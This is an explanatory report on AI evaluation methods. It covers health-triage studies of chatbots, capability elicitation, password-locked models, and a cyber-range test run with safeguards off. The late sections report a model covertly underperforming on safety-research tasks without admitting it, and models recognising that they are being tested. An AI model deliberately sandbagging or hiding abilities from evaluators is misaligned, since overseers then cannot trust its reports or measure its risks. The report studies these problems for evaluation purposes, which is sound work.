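| Dates | The first and last day of testing | OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, midway through Klem and Peters' test |
| Account | The plan, and how many accounts | Plans differ in models and limits |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, tools, memory and any system prompt, including those left at default | Switching off GPT 5.4's reasoning cost it about 9 points on WinoGrande |
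| Conversation | New or continuing chat, and the number of turns | GPT-4o's gap closed after 15 turns |
| Input | The full prompt and how it was entered | One app turned long pasted questions into file attachments |
| Runs and grading | The number of runs, their spread, the grader and any excluded answers | GPT-4o found far more softened criticism than people did |

An invented entry might read: "ChatGPT website, Plus plan, two accounts, GPT-6 Sol at its default effort, 1 to 3 December 2026; search on, memory off; a new chat for each question; five runs, scores from 81% to 86%." If a setting is hidden, the report should say so, because a reader may otherwise assume the tester controlled it.

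Companies already do part of this. In its system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI (2026) says the scores are for the version it shipped on 26 February. It also warns that scores for older models may differ from those in earlier cards because it retested the latest versions of those models. A reader comparing cards who missed this warning could mistake an update for an error.

Testing the product itself is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services, so one run of their 1,458 prompts takes more than a day. Terms of service may also forbid automated use of a chat app, even for research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies provide an API that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible, which would let outsiders test it at scale. The API would need to include the router, or testers could not see when ChatGPT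 switches a sensitive conversation to another model.

Until such an API exists, a tester can run most questions through the ordinary API and repeat a sample in the app. With about 200 questions, the tester would detect a gap as large as GPT 5.4's on WinoGrande but would often miss a 3-point gap. Even a perfect match would apply only to the tester's wording, not to the way ordinary users write questions.

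## Health advice tests on consumer chatbots

A medical chatbot can look expert or unsafe depending on whether a test measures what the model knows, what the product says when a patient asks naturally, or what people do with the answer. In an Oxford-led experiment, models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who used the same models did worse than people without a chatbot. In a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, about half of the answers to emergencies were not urgent enough. A follow-up showed that this share depends heavily on how testers ask for the answer and score it.

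*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

### Chatbots alone and with users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, a model that searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

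Participants read one or two of ten scenarios that described the symptoms as their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants' conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

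When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in no more than about 48% of cases.

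### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost at each step.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

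On average, the models scored about 26 points lower in conversations with users than when given the full scenario, often because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

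At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were little better than random picks from the models' suggestions.

Part of this second loss comes from the scoring, because a longer list is more likely to contain a correct condition. If each suggestion independently had a 34% chance of being right, a list of 2.21 conditions would include a correct one about 60% of the time, and a list of 1.33 about 43%. Shorter lists could explain roughly half of the second loss. This problem does not affect the figures for the course of action, because everyone chose a single option. The loss there was much smaller, at least 12 points, partly because the models were often wrong themselves.

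Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models usually scored high enough to pass on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among users. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not indicate which conditions real people would miss.

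The participants were imagining their symptoms. Someone who is really ill can notice and report more than a written scenario contains, but may also be frightened or confused. The chatbots were plain interfaces to 2024 models, without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory. A better model might help by asking for the missing facts, as doctors do.

Current tests suggest that models are still poor at questioning patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), AI models and resident physicians questioned a simulated patient in 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians used 40% fewer turns. The quickest model stopped after five turns and was right in 25% of cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they start with a case already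 put into clear medical form.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, or how urgently it judged that someone needed care, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, making 60 short case descriptions. They tested each description under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and a friend's or relative's opinion. They collected 960 answers through the product's website, where ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini that reasons before answering.

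Every answer had to include one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Thirty vignettes had a single correct letter. ChatGPT Health did well on the middle levels, with 93.0% of answers right for B and 76.9% for C. But in emergencies, 33 of its 64 answers (51.6%) were C instead of D. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 64.8% to a doctor and none to the emergency department.

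The 64 emergency answers came from only four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer pointed out the small number of emergencies before publication. The researchers then added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health missed none of these emergencies in 128 answers.

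Counting all the emergencies together would reduce the miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often real patients would get bad advice, because the researchers did not choose the cases to match how often each emergency occurs. Still, ChatGPT Health recognised the textbook emergencies but was unreliable when the danger lay in how the illness might develop. In one asthma case, its response mentioned an early sign of respiratory failure but then explained it away.

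In borderline cases, where doctors accepted two adjacent levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time with a friend's or relative's opinion and 3.3% of the time without one. Some of these opinions were falsely reassuring and others falsely alarming. Of the 40 shifts in all, 21 were towards less urgent care. Adding laboratory results and similar findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% but did not improve accuracy in emergency cases.

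ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, but it did so inconsistently. For one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. It appeared for only four of 14 suicide-related vignettes. A test through the API would not have revealed this fault because the banner is separate from the model's answer.

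OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that the product was unlikely to do better with real patients, because real patients leave out facts. In their reply to reviewers, however, they accepted that only a direct test on natural questions could show whether it would.

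### Whether the answer format caused the misses

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected to the study's prompt, which required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. They wrote their own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models through the API, 25 times with a required letter and 25 times with a free-text answer.

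When they answered in free text, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to answer with a letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 still chose the emergency department every time, but GPT-5.2 chose it in only 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In this case, requiring a letter made three models look worse.

The researchers later repeated the test with the original study's 60 vignettes, and this time the models scored better when they had to answer with a letter. Six models answered each vignette twice. The table shows how many of 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department. It gives both counts where the two AI judges that scored the free text disagreed.

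| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share not urgent enough | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text answers scored badly partly because the scale has no level for same-day care. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told patients to check their blood sugar, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they could not take one. The judges had to score the main recommendation and rated it C. A doctor who reviewed two of the disputed answers agreed with the letter rating but considered the advice safe.

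Many of these answers were also only the start of a consultation. In 60% of the free-text answers across all 60 vignettes, the model made its advice to seek more urgent care conditional on facts it did not have. In 37%, it asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier general claim that natural wording corrects triage errors. They also changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability". The models generated new answers for each format, so a difference between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. The team tested models through the API rather than ChatGPT Health, so their results cannot show that the product triages correctly.

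The asthma case without measurements scored badly in every format, so format cannot be the whole explanation. The three doctors in the original study agreed it was an emergency. The doctor who reviewed the follow-up disagreed because the patient could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times. A better prompt would not resolve this medical disagreement.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before testers score its advice. In the ketoacidosis case, for instance, the patient could report a high blood sugar reading in the second message. A model would pass if it then told the patient to go to the emergency department. If it still suggested waiting, it would fail, and the test format would not explain the failure.

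### Later tests of chatbots

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI also reported that the model performed close to its strongest models on the company's own health tests. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In July, OpenAI made ChatGPT's health features available to more US adults.

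That month, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). The prompt asked for a clear, concise reply to a patient and did not require a letter. Respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. The table shows results from the first of two rounds.

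| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Not urgent enough, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Not urgent enough, 50 high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

This is better evidence about ordinary use than the ChatGPT Health study, because the chatbots answered in their own words and the scale included same-day care. ChatGPT's 8% is still four emergencies out of 50 in which a patient might have waited too long. The fall from 52% to 8% does not measure OpenAI's progress, since the product, questions and scoring were all different. Xiao and colleagues sent only one message per conversation and could not see which version of each model was answering.

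Other tests have found chatbots too cautious. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* gave 45 real patients' cases to ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. In 88% of their errors, the models recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. With a plain prompt, they recognised the two emergencies every time but only 13.4% of the cases that needed no medical care. A prompt based on how experienced people make quick decisions raised that figure to 29.8%, though the models then missed an emergency in 2% of trials. Better instructions could therefore reduce some of the excess caution and show more of what the models can do.

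### Whether patients can judge the advice

A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests that patients often cannot tell good medical advice from bad, so training chatbots on their ratings may not make the chatbots safer. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well. ChatGPT's more accurate answers also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

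A chatbot's stated confidence does not help patients spot mistakes either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers that recommended too little urgency for a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23, and in 95.6% of answers overall.

A larger study at Google also found that patients and clinicians judge different things. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, had 802 US adults use an AI system to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, while others used an assistant, built on the same model, that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the clinician.

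Clinicians and participants both rated the purpose-built assistant significantly higher, but the two groups' ratings were not significantly correlated. The study shows that a different set-up can make the same model more useful to patients, although the researchers measured how well patients prepared rather than their health.

### Which question each study answered

The studies cover different steps between a model's knowledge and a patient's decision, and people no longer get many of the models that were tested.

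| Study | What it measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, models alone | What the model knows | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, API, 2024 |
| Bean and colleagues, with participants | What people do with the answers | The same |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | What the product says to an exam-style prompt | ChatGPT Health on GPT-5 mini, January 2026 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | How wording and answer format change the result | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, API, 2026 |
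| Xiao and colleagues | What the product says to a single patient-style question | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, July 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | How well a purpose-built assistant prepares people for a visit | A Google study, one model in two set-ups, 2026 |

Repeating the Oxford-led experiment with a current product would show whether better models now lead people to better decisions.

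News coverage often merges these questions. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) covers the Oxford-led study under a headline about ChatGPT, although two of the study's three models came from other companies and performance was lost mainly in the interaction between model and user. Medical Brief quoted an outside expert who said that ChatGPT Health had told 64.8% of "completely safe individuals" to seek immediate care, but it had advised most of those patients to see a doctor within weeks.

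The same article reported that ChatGPT Health was nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms after a friend's reassurance. That number comes from an odds ratio of 11.7 in a statistical model of borderline cases only. The recommendation changed only about four times as often after such reassurance, and nearly half of all the changes were towards more urgent care.

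## Measuring the most a model can do

The health studies measured what ordinary people get from a chatbot. Before releasing a model, a company also has to estimate what a skilled and determined person could get from it. A chat product may refuse a dangerous request, or answer it vaguely, even though the underlying model could do the task. The refusal stops protecting anyone once a user finds a jailbreak, or a thief copies the weights and retrains them. Safety decisions therefore need an estimate of the most the model can do, and a weak result from a restricted chat product is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability.

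OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, depend on such estimates. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. To rule it out, OpenAI would have needed testers to try hard to get a high score and still get a low one. OpenAI later decided that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

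### Prompts and repeated attempts

Prompting takes less effort than other forms of elicitation. A tester rewrites the instructions, adds worked examples and removes anything that might lead to a worse answer. Small cues can affect how well a model answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

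A prompt can also help too much. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if it shows that ability in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt.

The tester can also let the model try several times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then

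P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts only help someone who can recognise the success. A program that passes its tests is easy to pick out, but ten plausible plans for a chemistry experiment are not much use to a person who can't tell which one works.

A model's average score does not show how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose two models each solve 20% of a set of tasks when given one attempt per task. One has a 20% chance of solving each task, while the other has a 40% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. With ten attempts per task, the first model would solve about 89% of the tasks at least once, and the second about 50%. Testers therefore need to repeat each task instead of extrapolating from the average.

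### Which failures to fix

An agent can fail a long task because the problem is too hard or because a tool crashed. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, distinguishes "real" failures from "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix.

In METR's procedure, testers first work on a set of practice tasks. They look for the most important causes of failure, improve the harness or train the model further, and try again. They then run a separate set of test tasks, so that they don't report results on tasks they used to improve the set-up. If a spurious failure still occurs, they may count the run as a success, patch the individual fault, or fix the cause and run the task again. Real failures on the test tasks count against the model.

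The choice between these options can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 test tasks, and a broken tool caused 12 of its 30 failures. Its score is 40% if the testers count those 12 tasks as failures and 64% if they count them as successes. If they repair the tool and repeat the 12 tasks, and the model solves seven, the score is 54%. Repeating the tasks gives the best estimate but takes the most work.

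METR acknowledges that testers following its procedure may miss a weakness that somebody could easily fix, or excuse a real failure. It hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month, but testers often get less time. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because small changes to the harness had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

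Better methods may also appear after testing ends, so METR has studied what "safety margin" to add for later improvements. If a company considered a score of 50% dangerous and expected later improvements to add 15 points, it would have to treat a measured score of 40% as dangerous.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The harness can matter more than any prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score measures how efficiently the model acts relative to a human baseline. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

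The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the test, explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts the conversation when it gets too long. If the model works out on move 12 that touching a red square reverses the controls, that reasoning is still available on move 40 in the adapted harness, at least in summary, but is lost in the standard one unless the model wrote it down.

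OpenAI had described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At that time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

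| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The effect of the harness also depends on reasoning effort. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted one, it scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium upwards. Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory by letting the model work out again what it had forgotten. The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes maximum effort on the standard harness with high effort on the adapted one. At high effort on both, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, a gap of 45 points.

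Spending does not explain the gap, since at medium effort the standard run cost $48,090 and the adapted run $19,285. The adapted run cost less because a model that retains its earlier reasoning needs fewer moves and less text to finish a game.

### Whether the adaptation reveals ability or adds it

Most of the 60-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol must come from the models, because Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two kinds of help. Sol also got that score on the public games, which seem to have been the easier set for it. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but a harness cannot play the games without a capable model.

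The adapted harness reveals ability by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because it contains no rules of the games and gives the model only what it worked out for itself. François Chollet, who devised the test, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every API user can turn on. He admits that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

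The standard harness lets a model take notes, so a model that always knew what to write down would lose little when its reasoning disappeared. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on that harness, about 11 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, so part of Astra's gap may be a real weakness in deciding what to record. A developer whose software does not keep OpenAI's hidden reasoning would run into the same weakness.

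*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a clearer case of added ability, a system built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short batches of moves, then records the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts. These are methods for investigating an unfamiliar game, the skill ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any single component. The competition allowed such systems, but Chollet's rule would exclude this one from a comparison of models.

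So OpenAI's adaptation mostly reveals ability, while Frieder's system also adds some. The distinction matters a great deal when comparing models, since Fable leads Astra on the standard harness. It matters less for a safety decision, because an attacker with a good harness is just as dangerous whether the skill comes from the weights or from the software around them.

OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. If so, the adapted score is also closer to what its customers get, and the standard test understated both deployed and latent capability. But the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave only the 99.9% figure, so readers could not tell from it how much the result depended on the harness.

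### Models trained to hide a skill

If prompts and tools fail, testers can train the model further on the task. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced plans to use this method in their safety evaluations. It is hard to know whether the method works, because testers who find nothing cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it well. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by using models in which they had hidden abilities on purpose.

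Researchers trained "password-locked" models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For example, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to write programs as badly as a model with 1 billion unless it saw the password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

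Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so the model must still have had the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

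The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to look for dangerous skills. The same problem arises if a model becomes better than any human expert, because nobody can write a demonstration at its level.

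Testers who can recognise good answers but cannot write them may use reinforcement learning instead. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in criticising code. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a poor mathematician, seldom produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

These locks were fairly easy to break. The researchers did not specifically design them to resist clever prompts, and a simple password rule may differ from whatever hides a skill in a real model. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success against a weak lock is little evidence that a method would work on a more capable model. The paper introduces test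 models that better resist both prompting and further training.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a second kind of password lock, which trains the model's internal activity as well as its answers to differ when the password is absent. To find the parts of the model involved, the researchers write the opening words of some replies, which partly restores the hidden skill, and compare those replies with the model's normal ones. Outside testers can rarely do this with a commercial model because it requires access to the weights.

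A low score can have causes other than product settings. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research and 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research, and that it often did not admit to holding back (recounted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). OpenAI linked the gap to ethical doubts in the model's reasoning and did not attribute it to product tuning.

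Models can also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored slightly lower on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have been holding back. The scores alone cannot show whether it was, but training a copy of the model on a few expert demonstrations might.

### A cyber test with the safeguards off

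Refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do. OpenAI reports that in tests using jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a tester counted refusals as failures, Astra could look less capable than Sol only because it had stronger safeguards. Companies therefore give some testers a version without these safeguards.

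The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used such versions in the test described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the network's research section and gave them no further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

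Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably higher. The five hours in the headline is presumably the time of the fastest run. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

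GPT-6 Astra took longer, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures. Time limits may help explain why an earlier test of the same model had a less alarming result. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two tests also used different targets, so time limits may not be the whole reason.

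Some features of AISI's test made success easier. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems were there to respond to the attack. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. The result therefore does not show that either model could break into a well-run company from outside.

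The comparison between the models is more reliable, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same accidental advantage. Correcting the error and repeating the runs would show how much the error had helped. AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, so this test may not have measured the most the models can do.

### What ordinary users could achieve

Heavy elicitation can greatly overstate what most people could do with a model. AISI says its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public products, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Someone using ChatGPT faces refusals and usage limits, and probably lacks the skill to run an agent for two days. In the Oxford-led health experiment, the models did well alone, but people using them lost most of that advantage, even though they were not trying to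 get around safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, which many early users disliked, also takes some skill to use well, according to Mowshowitz.

Over time, though, methods that once needed experts become available to others. The winning systems in the 2026 ARC Prize competition are open source, and Frieder's ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. Any developer can turn on the settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A version without safeguards should spread less easily, because an outsider would have to steal it or find a reliable jailbreak.

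Testers could better inform both kinds of reader by publishing scores for several set-ups, as in this invented example of a test of dangerous tasks.

| Set-up (all scores invented) | Score | Who could achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app at default settings | 3% | Any user |
| Chat app, careful prompts and ten attempts per task | 9% | A patient user who can recognise a correct answer |
| API with a public harness | 22% | A programmer |
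| Safeguards off, expert team with a month to work | 70% | The developer, or someone who has stolen the weights |

Reporting only the 70% would exaggerate the present danger from ordinary users, and reporting only the 3% would hide what someone could do with a stolen model. The 22% is the figure most likely to go out of date, because it rises whenever someone publishes a better harness. A low score in the last row would be reassuring about all the other rows, provided the expert team had made a serious effort.

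## What the public sees of AI progress

In spring 2026, people shared clips of ChatGPT's voice mode failing a simple question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. At the same time, OpenAI's best coding agent could work alone for an hour and restructure an entire program. Someone who had seen only the clips would think very differently about AI from a programmer who used the agent every day.

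The product people use seems to affect how useful they think AI is now, but it is a weaker explanation for why almost everyone, including specialists, underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Karpathy's two explanations

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at the carmaker Tesla, said that many people still judged AI by a free version of ChatGPT they had tried at some point in the previous year. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he contrasted them with professionals who ran models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6 inside Codex or Claude Code.

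Karpathy's other explanation applies even to people who pay $200 a month. Models have improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests, because these tasks suit reinforcement learning. Essays and advice have no such test. He added that businesses pay more for technical work, so AI companies assign more staff to it. A subscriber who mostly uses AI for searching and writing may therefore see little of the progress.

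Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people assumed. The AI that people can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, voice mode answered April 2024, which Willison took as a sign of a GPT-4o-era model. That is weak evidence on its own, but Karpathy also thought OpenAI had neglected voice mode. If they were right, the clips showed technology about two years old.

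Ethan Mollick had made a similar complaint in December 2023. When he asked audiences for a show of hands, almost everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one had used GPT-4, which was then available only to subscribers. He thought that by giving away the "bad" AI, OpenAI was keeping most people from seeing why a minority found the technology so important.

Some progress is invisible to everyone outside the companies. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. These delays are short compared with two years, so old and free products probably hide more progress from most people than secrecy does.

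Karpathy's two explanations lead to different predictions. If people are judging by an old model, a better one should change their minds. If progress is concentrated in technical work, a better model will not change their minds unless they also change what they use AI for. The car wash question has one correct answer that a computer could easily check, so the voice model's age explains that failure better. The second explanation fits Arena's text votes, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored no higher in November 2026 than the older Opus 4.6.

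Everyday answers have improved too, but in ways that are hard to notice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made about half as many hallucinated claims as the previous default model. If the share of false claims fell from 4% to 2%, a user who checked ten claims would find no error 66% of the time with the old model and 82% with the new one, and most users would notice no difference.

### GPT-5 as a sign of a slowdown

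After GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a broken router and an unpopular tone, some commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. Others took the launch as support for the view that AI is "normal technology", which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had set out that April in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

GPT-5 nudged some readers towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two responded that these readers might not have understood the view. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. Their view does not require models to stop improving, so a disappointing launch is not evidence for it.

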